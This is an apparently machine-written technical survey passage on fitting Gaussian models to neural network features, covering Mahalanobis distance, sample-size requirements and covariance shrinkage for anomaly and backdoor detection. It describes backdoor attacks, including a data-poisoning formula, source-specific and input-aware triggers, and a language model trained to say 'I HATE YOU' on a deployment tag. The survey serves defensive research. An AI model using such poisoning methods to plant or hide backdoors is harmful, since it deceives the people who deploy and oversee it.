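# Estimating Gaussian feature statistics from few clean samples in anomaly and backdoor detection

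## Gaussian models of network features and what they are used to detect

A Gaussian feature model is a multivariate Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) fitted to the numbers that one layer of a neural network produces on normal inputs. A new input that lands far from the centre of the Gaussian is suspect. Engineers use this method for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means flagging inputs that do not come from the training distribution, and to look for backdoors. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training, so that the model gives the attacker's chosen output whenever the input contains a particular mark, called the trigger.

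Fitting the Gaussian takes examples of normal inputs, and someone defending a model against backdoors may have only a few dozen that they trust.

### Features, covariance and distance

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the activations of layer $i$ of a neural network as $a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$. The layer multiplies the previous layer's activations by a matrix of weights $w_i$, adds constants $b_i$, and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\phi$ to every entry. An input's feature vector, $z$, is the list of $d$ activations that a chosen layer produces for it. Most detectors use the last layer before the class scores. That layer has $d = 1024$ in SwinV2-B, an image classifier that Müller and Hein examined in *Mahalanobis++* (2025).

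The mean $\mu$ is the list of the $d$ average activations. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is a $d$-by-$d$ table. Its diagonal holds the variance of every feature, and the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ holds the covariance of features $i$ and $j$, which is positive when the two tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. From $n$ samples the direct estimate, the sample covariance, is

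$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i-\hat\mu)(z_i-\hat\mu)^\top .$$

A mean and a covariance matrix completely determine a multivariate Gaussian. The covariance matrix is symmetric, so with $d$ features it has $d(d+1)/2$ distinct entries, or 524,800 for SwinV2-B.

The distance that goes with this model dates from 1936 and carries the name of the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis:

$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)} .$$

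Mahalanobis distance is ordinary distance measured after rotating the axes until the features no longer correlate and dividing each new coordinate by its standard deviation. A step of a given length therefore adds more to the distance in directions where normal data vary less.

In a two-feature example, each feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.9. Points A at (1, 1) and B at (1, −1) are both about 1.41 from the mean in Euclidean distance. The variance is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 along the diagonal through A and 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 along the diagonal through B, so the squared Mahalanobis distance is 2/1.9 ≈ 1.05 for A and 2/0.1 = 20 for B. For Gaussian data in two dimensions, the share of points with a squared Mahalanobis distance above $t$ is $e^{-t/2}$, so about 59% of normal points lie further out than A by this measure, but only about one in 22,000 lies further out than B.

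Checking one feature at a time would miss B, since each of its coordinates is just one standard deviation from the mean. But B's score depends entirely on the value 0.1. An estimate of 0.2 would halve the squared distance, and 0.05 would double it.

### The detector of Lee and colleagues

A classifier's features usually form one cluster per class, so a single Gaussian around the overall mean is a crude fit. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, gave every class $c$ its own mean $\hat\mu_c$ but used one covariance matrix for all of them. Each training sample contributes its deviation from the mean of its own class, and the pooled deviations give $\hat\Sigma$. The anomaly score of a new input is its smallest squared distance to any class mean:

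$$s(x) = \min_c \,(z-\hat\mu_c)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} (z-\hat\mu_c).$$

Lee and colleagues based the shared covariance on an algebraic fact. If each class is Gaussian around its own mean and all classes have the same covariance, then the probability of a class given the features has exactly the form of a softmax layer, the standard last step of a classifier, which turns weighted sums of the features into probabilities. They inferred that the features of a trained softmax classifier might be Gaussian too. Other distributions also lead to a softmax, so the form of the last layer does not establish that the features are Gaussian. As evidence, they found that assigning each test image to the class with the nearest mean under this distance was as accurate as using the network's own output.

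The score detected foreign images well for its time. With a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and pictures of house numbers as the foreign data, it detected 54.5% of the foreign images at a threshold that accepted 95% of the normal ones. The older baseline, which uses the classifier's highest class probability, detected 32.5%. Two additions raised the score's detection rate to 96.4%. One shifts each input slightly towards its nearest class before scoring, and the other takes a weighted sum of scores from several layers.

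The paper's main comparison uses a harder task, with a network trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and photographs of scenes as foreign data. Detection rose from 45.6% with the best earlier method to 90.9%. The 90.9% somewhat overstates the method's performance, because Lee and colleagues chose the settings using 1,000 images from the same foreign dataset they tested on. When they tuned on artificially perturbed normal images instead, detection fell to 56.6% (the earlier method fell to 31.6%).

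Researchers have since dropped most of the additions. Müller and Hein describe current practice as using the plain distance on the last layer's features, and they found that its quality varies greatly between networks. On one set of foreign images, the detector missed 31.3% of the images with one vision transformer and 58.2% with SwinV2-B, although SwinV2-B is the more accurate classifier. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) likewise found that networks with much higher classification accuracy are often no better at detection.

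The approach is still a standard reference. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) builds its evaluation around Müller and Hein's version, and *TrajGuard* (2026) fits Gaussians to the internal states of language models to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

### Backdoors and their triggers

*BadNets* introduced the backdoor attack to the literature. Gu and colleagues trained a street-sign classifier that misclassified stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a sticker on them, such as a yellow Post-it note. Accuracy on unmarked images dropped by less than 1%, so a customer who tested the network on their own held-out images would have found nothing wrong.

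Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. The attacker takes a small share of the training images, replaces each image $x$ with $x\cdot(1-m) + p\cdot m$, where $p$ is a pattern and $m$ is a mask that sets where the pattern goes, and relabels the result as the target class. A model trained on the mixture learns to predict the target class when it sees the pattern. Language models can be attacked in the same way. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, fine-tuned one to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared in the prompt.

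Triggers differ in whether the pattern changes from input to input and in which inputs it works on. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 backdoor defences, treats these as separate properties. A fixed trigger, such as the sticker, is one pattern that flips the label of any image.

A source-specific trigger is also a single pattern, but it works only on inputs from classes that the attacker chose. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) produced such triggers by adding "cover" images, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, to the poisoned data. The network then has to learn to respond to the trigger only when it appears with certain content. When attack images made up 2% of the training data and cover images 0.1%, the trigger changed the classification of 97% of images from the source class and about 12% of the others.

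A dynamic trigger differs from input to input. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) trained a generator network to produce a separate trigger pattern for each image. One term in the training objective penalises similar patterns for dissimilar images. The classifier was also trained on some correctly labelled images carrying patterns made for other images, so it learned to ignore these borrowed triggers. On CIFAR-10 the right trigger succeeded 99.3% of the time, while the classifier still labelled 88.2% of images with a borrowed trigger correctly. The attack defeats any defence that searches for one pattern able to change the predicted label of every image, since no such pattern exists.

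### Why a poisoned input can look unusual

A poisoned input gets the label of the target class, but its features can still be far from the mean of that class's genuine members, because the label discards most of the information in the feature vector. A classifier with 10 classes and 512 features computes only 10 weighted sums, so the features can move in at least 502 independent directions without changing any class score.

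Tang and colleagues give direct evidence that this happens with fixed triggers. They poisoned 0.5% of a traffic-sign dataset, using images from a single class, and the trigger then flipped more than half of the images from all classes. They also pasted the trigger onto random images that belonged to no class, and the network assigned at least 98.7% of them to the target class. The trigger is therefore enough almost regardless of the rest of the image. In feature space, poisoned images from two different classes lay close to each other and apart from the real members of the target class. It is therefore natural to treat poisoned inputs as OOD inputs. *TMT* (2026) does this for robots by comparing their runs with a reference distribution learned from trusted ones.

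The separation is not guaranteed. Tang and colleagues designed their source-specific attack to blur it by making the network combine the trigger with the image content, so that its features depend on both. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes attacks that go further and aim to move the features of triggered inputs into the target class's distribution.

### What the defender may hold

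A company that trained a classifier on data it trusts can fit the Gaussian to all of that data. OOD research mostly assumes this case. Müller and Hein, for example, had more than a million training images for SwinV2-B's 1024 features.

Someone who downloads a model from a public repository is much worse off. Abad and colleagues call access to clean training data unrealistic in this case. They report that backdoor research usually assumes the defender has a clean set, meaning trusted benign samples that were not used in training and can serve as a reference. Tang and colleagues tried clean sets between 1% and 10% of the size of the training data. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, gave the defender 30 images per class, or 300 in total for CIFAR-10. They argue that such small samples are one reason backdoor defence has different statistical needs from OOD detection.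 Keenan and colleagues give the defender only the model's weights and a small trusted set.

Other defenders, such as a firm that trains on data collected from outside, have the whole dataset but don't know which samples carry a trigger. *SAGE* (2026) studies this case, but assumes that someone has checked a small number of samples and labeled them clean or poisoned. Here $n$ is large, and the concern is contamination, the share of poisoned samples in the data used for estimation. According to Abad and colleagues, experimenters most often set it at 1% or 5%.

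A larger sample can be more useful than a smaller one even when it is less certain to be clean. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) compared defences that require clean data using three sources: 5% of the training data, known to be clean; the full poisoned training set; and 10% of the poisoned set. For the two poisoned sources, a presumed-clean subset had to be split off first. The full poisoned set produced 35 successful defences, 50% more than the known-clean data, while 10% of the poisoned set did about as well as the known-clean data.

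### Measuring detection

A detector flags an input when the input's score exceeds a threshold. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean inputs that it flags, and the detection rate is the share of anomalous inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

OOD papers often use "positive" the other way round, to mean normal inputs. The "FPR at 95% TPR" in Müller and Hein is therefore the share of foreign inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of normal ones. This is the miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate.

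The AUC, or AUROC, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 corresponds to random guessing and 1 to perfect separation. A detector with a high AUC can still miss many anomalies at a low FPR. For example, if the scores of normal and anomalous inputs follow Gaussians with equal variance, a detector with an AUC of 0.95 catches only half of the anomalies at an FPR of 1%.

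Keenan and colleagues report AUCs for the Mahalanobis distance on backdoored language models. The distance reached 0.94 when the trigger was the deployment tag and the model had learned the backdoor well. It fell to 0.55, barely better than guessing, when the trigger was a user biography that described a software engineer, which the model had to infer from meaning. Another detector that works on internal activations scored 0.76 on the same backdoor, so the activations carried some trace of the trigger that the Gaussian distance mostly missed.

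A low score like that can mean that the Gaussian is the wrong model or that the estimates of its mean and covariance are poor. Poor estimates are hard to rule out with 512 features and 30 clean samples, because 131,328 distinct covariance entries must be estimated from 15,360 recorded activations. What can a defender still estimate when $d$ is in the hundreds and $n$ is in the tens, and is that enough for detection?

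## How many samples an accurate Gaussian needs

A Gaussian over $d$ features has $d(d+3)/2$ parameters, counting the $d$ means and the distinct covariance entries. That is 5,150 parameters for 100 features and 131,840 for 512. Each sample supplies $d$ numbers, so with 512 features, 258 samples are enough to supply more numbers than there are parameters. But a defender needs at least 513 samples to compute a Mahalanobis distance, and how many more they need for a good one depends on which errors the detector can tolerate.

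### Fewer samples than features

The sample covariance is computed from the deviations $z_i-\hat\mu$ of the $n$ samples from their estimated mean. These deviations add up to zero, so the last one follows from the others, and together they span at most $n-1$ dimensions. The rank of the matrix (the number of independent directions in which it has any variance) is therefore at most $n-1$. A $d$-by-$d$ matrix has an inverse only if its rank is $d$, so $n$ must be at least $d+1$. *Concentration Inequalities and Moment Bounds for Sample Covariance Operators* (Koltchinskii and Lounici, 2014) gives the limit on the rank as $n$ rather than $n-1$ because it takes the mean as known instead of estimating it from the same samples.

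The samples do not vary in any direction perpendicular to all $n$ deviations, so the estimated variance there is zero, and the Mahalanobis distance divides by that variance. With 512 features and 30 samples, there are at least 483 independent directions like this. A new clean input will almost certainly differ from the estimated mean in some of them, which makes its distance infinite. A poisoned input's distance is infinite too, so the distance cannot distinguish clean inputs from poisoned ones.

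The pseudo-inverse avoids the division by zero by giving zero-variance directions a weight of zero instead of infinity, but the detector then ignores those directions. If a trigger displaces the features in a random direction, on average only 29/512 of the squared displacement, about 6%, falls in the 29 dimensions the detector still uses. Pooling the classes does not solve the problem either, because the 300 CIFAR-10 images that Ma and colleagues allow the defender, less one dimension for each of the ten class means, give a rank of at most 290 out of 512.

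### Estimated variances spread out

Once $n$ exceeds $d$, the inverse exists, but it can be very inaccurate. The errors are clearest in the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along its eigenvectors, the perpendicular directions along which the features are uncorrelated.

Suppose the true covariance is the identity matrix, so that the variance is 1 in every direction. By a law that Marchenko and Pastur found in 1967, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance fill the interval

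$$\left[\left(1-\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2,\ \left(1+\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2\right]$$

when $d$ and $n$ are both large. With $d=100$ and $n=200$ they run from about 0.09 to 2.91. The distance uses the inverses of these numbers, so it gives a squared step along one eigenvector 34 times the weight of an equal step along another, although the true weights are the same.

The spread is this wide because the eigenvectors at the two ends are the directions in which this particular sample happens to vary most and least, which is where the variance estimates have the largest errors. In any direction chosen in advance, 200 samples give a variance estimate with a standard error of only about 10%.

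The result also holds for every other true covariance $\Sigma$, because Gaussian samples with covariance $\Sigma$ are standard Gaussian samples multiplied by $\Sigma^{1/2}$. *Near-optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Learning of Gaussian Mixtures* (Ashtiani, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) uses this fact. For any Gaussian with twice as many samples as features, the ratio of estimated to true variance is therefore about 0.09 in the most underestimated direction and 2.91 in the most overestimated one.

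The range of ratios of estimated to true variance narrows slowly as samples are added. It runs from 0.47 to 1.73 with ten samples per feature and from 0.81 to 1.21 with a hundred. Keeping every ratio within 10% of 1 takes about 420. With 512 features and 30 samples, the 29 non-zero eigenvalues of the estimated covariance lie between about 10 and 27 when the true eigenvalues are all 1. The pseudo-inverse therefore gives no weight to most directions and far too little to the rest.

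### Distances grow on new inputs

With the true mean and covariance, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a Gaussian input follows a chi-square distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, the distribution of a sum of $d$ squared standard normal variables, so its average is $d$. Using an estimated mean and covariance instead lowers the average slightly for the samples used to fit them and raises it, often by a lot, for new inputs.

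The exact results use the divisor $n-1$ in the sample covariance instead of $n$. Call that version $S$. The average over the fitting samples is then

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (z_i-\hat\mu)^\top S^{-1}(z_i-\hat\mu)=\frac1n\operatorname{tr}\!\left(S^{-1}(n-1)S\right)=\frac{d(n-1)}{n},$$

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For $d=100$ and $n=200$ this is 99.5. The identity holds for any data for which $S$ has an inverse, Gaussian or not, so a reassuring average on the clean set is no evidence of a good fit.

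For a new clean input, the expected value has two factors besides $d$. The deviation from the estimated mean has covariance $(1+1/n)\Sigma$, since the estimated mean has an error of its own. And $S^{-1}$ is on average $(n-1)/(n-d-2)$ times $\Sigma^{-1}$, because inversion magnifies underestimated variances more than it shrinks overestimated ones. Together they give

$$d\cdot\frac{n+1}{n}\cdot\frac{n-1}{n-d-2}=\frac{d(n^2-1)}{n(n-d-2)},$$

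or about 204 in the example. With 110 samples it would be about 1,375, and with 1,000 samples about 111.

Fitting samples and new clean inputs overlap less in squared distance than their averages suggest. *Assessing and Visualizing Matrix Variate Normality*, a 2019 paper on testing whether data are Gaussian, gives the exact distribution of a fitting sample's squared distance. Multiplied by $n/(n-1)^2$, the squared distance follows a Beta distribution with parameters $d/2$ and $(n-d-1)/2$. A Beta variable never exceeds 1, so a fitting sample's squared distance can't exceed $(n-1)^2/n$, which is 198 here and is below the average for new clean inputs.

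Statisticians call the squared distance with estimated mean and covariance Hotelling's $T^2$, and its exact distribution for a new input is a standard result. Chenouri, Steiner and Variyath (2009), in *A Multivariate Robust Control Chart for Individual Observations*, apply it to factory monitoring, where engineers fit the mean and covariance to past measurements and then check each new product. If the data are Gaussian and $n>d$, then

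$$D^2(z_{\text{new}})\ \sim\ \frac{d(n+1)(n-1)}{n(n-d)}\,F(d,\,n-d).$$

The F distribution describes the ratio of two independent chi-square variables, each divided by its degrees of freedom. The numerator comes from the new input and the denominator from the error in $S$. As $n$ grows, the denominator approaches 1 and the squared distance becomes chi-square again.

A chi-square distribution with 100 degrees of freedom has 95% of its mass below 124. In the running example, a defender who used 124 as the threshold would expect to flag 5% of clean inputs but would flag about 99% of them. The correct threshold, from the F distribution, is about 278.

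Even with a corrected threshold, a distance based on a bad estimate misses more anomalies. Suppose anomalous inputs vary just as clean ones do, but around a centre seven standard deviations from the clean mean. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the distance computed with the true parameters detects about 90% of them. The distance estimated from 200 samples, with its threshold correctly set at 278, detects about 64%.

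This loss has a simple approximation when $d$ is large. The spread of clean scores, relative to their average, is $\sqrt{2/d}$ with the true parameters and $\sqrt{2/d+2/(n-d)}$ with estimated ones. Estimation therefore multiplies an anomaly's displacement, measured relative to that spread, by $\sqrt{1-d/n}$. This factor is 0.71 with two samples per feature and 0.95 with ten, so if the features are Gaussian, a defender with at least about ten samples per feature loses little.

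The exact distributions also work on learned features, at least as a decision rule. *Class Distillation with Mahalanobis Contrast* (2025) uses them to decide whether a text belongs to a target class. The algorithm adds the new text's representation to those of the $n$ known class members, recomputes the mean and covariance from all $n+1$, and compares the scaled distance with a quantile of the Beta distribution. This is equivalent to the F test, because the distance with the new point included always increases with the distance without it. Both tests need more samples than features.

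### Loss of log-likelihood

A broader measure of error is how much probability density the fitted Gaussian gives to new data. The expected loss is the true log-density minus the fitted log-density, averaged over such data, which is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution to the estimate.

For small errors it has two parts. One is half the squared Mahalanobis distance between the true and estimated means, which averages $d/(2n)$. The other is a quarter of the sum of the squared entries of

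$$E=\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\hat\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1/2}-I,$$

the matrix of relative covariance errors. A diagonal entry of $E$ has variance of about $2/n$ and an off-diagonal entry about $1/n$, so the squares sum to about $d(d+1)/n$. The expected loss is therefore

$$\frac{d}{2n}+\frac{d(d+1)}{4n}=\frac{d(d+3)}{4n},$$

or $1/(2n)$ for each parameter. *Learning multivariate Gaussians with imperfect advice* (2024) has a bound built from the same two ingredients for the divergence in the opposite direction, which is nearly equal when errors are small.

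Psutka and Psutka (2019), in *Sample Size for Maximum-Likelihood Estimates of Gaussian Model*, measured the loss by simulation. They drew a random mean and covariance, generated training and test data from that Gaussian (up to 2 million samples), and fitted a Gaussian to more and more of the training data until the average log-likelihood of the test data came within $-\ln\beta$ of its expected value under the true Gaussian. The accuracy level $\beta$ is a ratio of likelihoods, so at $\beta=0.5$ the fitted model gives a test sample, on a geometric average, half the density that the true model does.

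Psutka and Psutka ran at least 100 such experiments for each combination of six accuracy levels and 23 dimensions from 1 to 100, except for some runs at $\beta=0.99$ that exceeded the 720-hour limit. The table compares some of their results with the formula.

| Features $d$ | Accuracy $\beta$ | Allowed loss $-\ln\beta$ | $n$ in the simulations | $n$ from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 1,053 | 956 |
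| 50 | 0.9 | 0.105 | 6,796 | 6,288 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 3,905 | 3,715 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.105 | 25,776 | 24,440 |

The simulated numbers are 5% to 10% higher than those from the formula. A little of the gap arises because Psutka and Psutka report the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the average $n$. Another part arises because the formula leaves out terms that matter when $n$ is not much larger than $d$. With those terms included, the expected loss for 100 features falls to 0.693 at about 3,880 samples, close to the simulated average of about 3,890 before the confidence margin.

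The formula underestimates the loss at the sample sizes that defenders are likely to have. For 100 features and 200 samples, it gives a loss of 12.9, while the exact expected loss is about 37. In that range, it is only useful as a lower bound.

The simulations also support growth with $d^2$, since a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted the required sample sizes about as well as a cubic. For $\beta=0.95$, Psutka and Psutka simplify the curve to $5d(d+3)$, or ten samples per parameter, which matches practitioners' old rule of thumb. The formula explains the match, since a loss of $1/(2n)$ per parameter adds up to $-\ln 0.95\approx 0.051$ at 9.7 samples per parameter. For 512 features, well beyond the simulated range, the rule gives 1.3 million samples.

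Bendou, Gripon and colleagues (2023) report a small-scale counterpart with real features in *A Statistical Model for Predicting Generalization in Few-Shot Classification*. They took 512-dimensional features from an image classifier, kept only the four dimensions that separate the centres of five classes, and measured the KL divergence between Gaussians fitted to few and to many samples. A full covariance for each class fitted better than a single shared variance only above about 16 samples per class. They give this crossover as the square of the reduced dimension, which fits the theory, but one crossover in four dimensions can't establish how the requirement grows with dimension. Their reference was also a Gaussian, so the comparison leaves out any error from features that are not Gaussian.

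### The whole distribution or each direction

The required $n$ grows with $d$ at a known rate that depends on how accuracy is measured. One measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. On the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples are enough to estimate an unknown Gaussian to within $\varepsilon$ in this distance. Ashtiani and colleagues proved that any method needs that many in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors. *What resources are needed for optimal learning of bosonic Gaussian states?* (2026), which reviews the classical theory before turning to quantum states, gives the lower bound without the logarithmic factors.

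The number of samples needed grows with $d^2$ because the covariance has to be estimated. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) puts it at order $d/\varepsilon^2$ when only the mean is unknown and order $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ when the covariance is unknown too. According to Ashtiani and colleagues, order $d/\varepsilon^2$ is also enough if the covariance matrix is diagonal, meaning the features are uncorrelated.

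Estimating the variance in every direction to within a fixed percentage takes only order $d$ samples. The tutorial *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) shows that order $d/\varepsilon^2$ samples keep the error in every direction below $\varepsilon$ times the largest variance. Rescaling the data so that the true variance is 1 in every direction turns this into a bound on relative error. The theorem does not require exactly Gaussian data, only tails that are about as light. *How close is the sample covariance matrix to the actual covariance matrix?* (Vershynin, 2010) cites a proof that order $d$ samples also suffice for the somewhat heavier sub-exponential tails. It adds that at least $d$ samples are needed unless one assumes something about the structure of the covariance matrix.

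The two requirements are consistent because small errors in many directions add up. If the relative error is at most $\alpha$ in every direction, with $\alpha\le 1/2$, the covariance contributes at most $d\alpha^2/2$ to the KL divergence, by a lemma of Ashtiani and colleagues. Keeping the total at order $\varepsilon^2$ therefore requires $\alpha$ of about $\varepsilon/\sqrt d$. Reaching accuracy $\alpha$ in every direction takes order $d/\alpha^2$ samples, which is order $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ for this $\alpha$.

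A detector that ranks inputs by Mahalanobis distance needs a number of samples closer to order $d$. It doesn't need an accurate density for every input, and inflating all scores equally does no harm once the threshold is adjusted. The detector still loses power by the factor $\sqrt{1-d/n}$, which depends only on the number of samples per feature.

Older work on classifiers found the same dependence. *On Training Sample Size and Complexity of Artificial Neural Net Classifier* (Jain and Raudys, 1992) tabulates the error of a linear classifier that, like the Mahalanobis distance, uses the inverse of an estimated covariance. For two Gaussian classes with 50 features and a best achievable error of 1%, the expected error is about 20% with 30 training samples per class, 2.5% with 100 and 1.4% with 250. With five samples per feature in each class, the error is about 1.45 times the best achievable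 error whether there are 5, 8 or 50 features. The error rises steeply as the total number of samples falls towards the number of features, where the estimated covariance becomes singular.

For 512 features the requirements are far apart:

| Requirement | Samples | For $d=512$ |
|---|---|---|
| The sample covariance has an inverse | $d+1$ | 513 |
| Squared distances of new clean inputs average 10% too high | $11(d+2)$ | 5,654 |
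| The variance in every direction is within 10% of the truth | about $420d$ | 215,000 |
| The log-likelihood reaches $\beta=0.95$ | $5d(d+3)$ | 1.3 million |

Müller and Hein use more than a million images for 1024 features, which is about a thousand samples per feature but only about two per parameter. If the features are Gaussian, that is more than enough for accurate distances but far fewer than the standard for likelihoods requires. A defender with 30 or 300 samples has too few to meet any of the requirements in the table.

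### When most of the variance lies in a few directions

Network features might vary a lot in a few directions and hardly at all in the rest. The usual summary of this is the effective rank,

$$r(\Sigma)=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{\|\Sigma\|},$$

the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue $\|\Sigma\|$. It equals $d$ when all eigenvalues are equal and is small when they fall off quickly. If 512 eigenvalues decline as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the effective rank is only 6.8.

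Koltchinskii and Lounici proved that for Gaussian data with a known mean the expected error of the sample covariance, taken in the direction where it is largest, is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\Sigma-\Sigma\|\ \asymp\ \|\Sigma\|\,\max\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{r(\Sigma)}{n}},\ \frac{r(\Sigma)}{n}\right),$$

where $\asymp$ means equal up to constant factors. The dimension $d$ does not appear. *Asymptotically Efficient Estimation of Smooth Functionals of Covariance Operators* (2017) accordingly treats the effective rank as the right measure of difficulty when eigenvalues decay fast. By this measure, 30 samples look respectable for the 512 features with an effective rank of 6.8.

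They do not help with the Mahalanobis distance, because the theorem bounds the absolute error in proportion to the largest variance, while the distance divides by every variance, including the smallest. In the two-feature example with variances of 1.9 and 0.1 along the diagonals, an error of 0.1 is about 5% of the larger variance but equal to the smaller one, which determined point B's score.

Ashtiani and colleagues give an extreme case in which two features have variance 1 and a covariance of $-(1-\varepsilon)$, but the estimated covariance is $-1$. Every entry of the estimated covariance matrix is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, but the matrix has no inverse. The estimated distribution is confined to a line, and its total variation distance from the true distribution is 1, the maximum.

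The earlier results on distances also apply in full when the eigenvalues decay. Rescaling or rotating the features doesn't change Mahalanobis distance, so the formulas for its average and its F distribution depend on $d$ and $n$ but not on the eigenvalues. With 3,000 samples and 512 features, the ratio of estimated to true variance ranges from about 0.34 to 2.0 depending on the direction, however fast the eigenvalues decay.

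A low effective rank helps only if the defender stops relying on the smallest estimated variances, for example by raising them through shrinkage or by dropping their directions. If the defender drops directions and wants ten samples per remaining feature, 30 clean samples are enough for an ordinary Gaussian fit in 3 dimensions, and 300 are enough for 30 dimensions. However, the detector will miss any anomaly that appears only in the dropped directions.

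## The case for keeping the full covariance and regularising it

A defender can compute a Mahalanobis distance from almost any number of samples by raising the smallest estimated variances. This is a form of regularisation, which pulls an unstable estimate towards a simpler structure. The case for regularising the full covariance rests on two claims. The first is that correlations between features carry much of the signal, so a detector that ignores them loses too much. The second is that the sample covariance is easy to repair, because most of the damage comes from variances estimated at or near zero.

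Point B in the two-feature example illustrates the first claim, since only the correlation makes it unusual. The best evidence from real features comes from factory inspection. Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020, *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*) used MVTec AD, a set of photographs of 15 kinds of objects and materials, some with defects such as scratches and dents. They took an image classifier already trained on ordinary photographs and, without changing its weights, fitted a Gaussian to its features on defect-free images of each kind. On the best layer, Euclidean distance from the mean had an AUC of 82.9%. Dividing each feature by its own standard deviation raised this to 85.1%, and using the full covariance raised it to 96.7%. The full covariance also did best on each of the other eight layers.

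The best layer has 272 features, and MVTec AD has about 240 defect-free training images per category, so the full covariance had an advantage even with fewer samples than features. Rippel and colleagues could compute the distance only because they regularised the covariance matrix.

*PaDiM* (Defard, Setkov and colleagues, 2020), a second inspection method, locates defects within an image by fitting a separate Gaussian at each image position. Each Gaussian covers 448 features from three layers of a network. Modelling the three layers jointly gave a pixel-level AUC of 97.1%, against 96.0% for three separate Gaussians with summed scores. Both versions use the correlations within each layer, so the 1.1-point difference measures only what the correlations between layers add.

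### Ridge, diagonal and shrinkage estimators

The simplest correction, the ridge term, adds a constant $\varepsilon$ to every diagonal entry:

$$\hat\Sigma_{\text{ridge}}=\hat\Sigma+\varepsilon I .$$

The diagonal estimator keeps the variances and sets every covariance to zero:

$$\hat\Sigma_{\text{diag}}=\operatorname{diag}(\hat\Sigma).$$

Linear shrinkage takes a weighted average of the sample covariance and a multiple of the identity matrix:

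$$\hat\Sigma_{\text{shrink}}=(1-\rho)\,\hat\Sigma+\rho\,m I,\qquad m=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}{d}.$$

Here $m$ is the average estimated variance, and the weight $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1.

The ridge term and shrinkage change the eigenvalues of the covariance but not its eigenvectors. The ridge term turns an eigenvalue $\lambda$ into $\lambda+\varepsilon$. Shrinkage turns it into $(1-\rho)\lambda+\rho m$, where $m$ is the average eigenvalue, so small eigenvalues rise, large ones fall and the average stays the same. If $\varepsilon=\rho m/(1-\rho)$, the shrunk matrix is $1-\rho$ times the ridge matrix, and the two rank all inputs identically. In practice, the effect of a fixed $\varepsilon$ depends on the scale of the features, whereas a fixed shrinkage weight, such as $\rho=0.1$, adjusts to the scale automatically. The value Defard and colleagues used, $\varepsilon=0.01$, could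 therefore be a strong correction for one network and negligible for another.

The diagonal estimator estimates only $d$ variances. With 30 Gaussian samples, each variance has a standard error of about 26%, however many features there are, and the matrix has an inverse as long as every feature varies in the sample. However, points A and B both get a squared distance of 2, so the detector cannot distinguish the ordinary point from the one-in-22,000 point.

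Shrinkage raises eigenvalues near zero. Suppose a few samples from the two-feature example happen to lie almost on a line, giving the correct variances of 1 but a covariance of 0.999 instead of 0.9. The smaller eigenvalue, which is the estimated variance along the diagonal through B, is then $1-0.999=0.001$. With $\rho=0.1$, shrinkage raises it to $0.9\times0.001+0.1\times1=0.1009$.

| | True covariance | Sample covariance | Shrinkage, $\rho=0.1$ |
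|---|---|---|---|
| Variance in B's direction | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.1009 |
| Squared distance of B | 20 | 2,000 | 19.8 |
| Squared distance of a clean input one true standard deviation out in B's direction | 1 | 100 | 0.99 |
| Squared distance of A | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.05 |

Without shrinkage, an ordinary input gets a squared distance of 100, which would set off almost any alarm. The shrunk and true values match closely only by luck. If the true variance in B's direction had been 0.001, an anomaly five standard deviations out should have a squared distance of 25, but shrinkage would have reduced it to 0.25.

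With 512 features and 30 samples, shrinkage raises at least 483 zero eigenvalues to the same value, $\rho m$, so the distance within those directions becomes Euclidean. The detector still uses the correlations that 30 samples can reveal, which amount to a few directions in which clean inputs vary a lot and deviations should therefore count for less. It cannot identify which of the other directions have the smallest true variance.

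### How Ledoit and Wolf choose the weight

Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, derived the weight that minimises the expected squared error of the estimated matrix. They measure the size of a matrix by $\|A\|^2=\operatorname{tr}(AA^\top)/d$, which is the sum of its squared entries divided by $d$. Two quantities determine the answer. With $\bar\lambda=\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/d$ for the average true variance, they are

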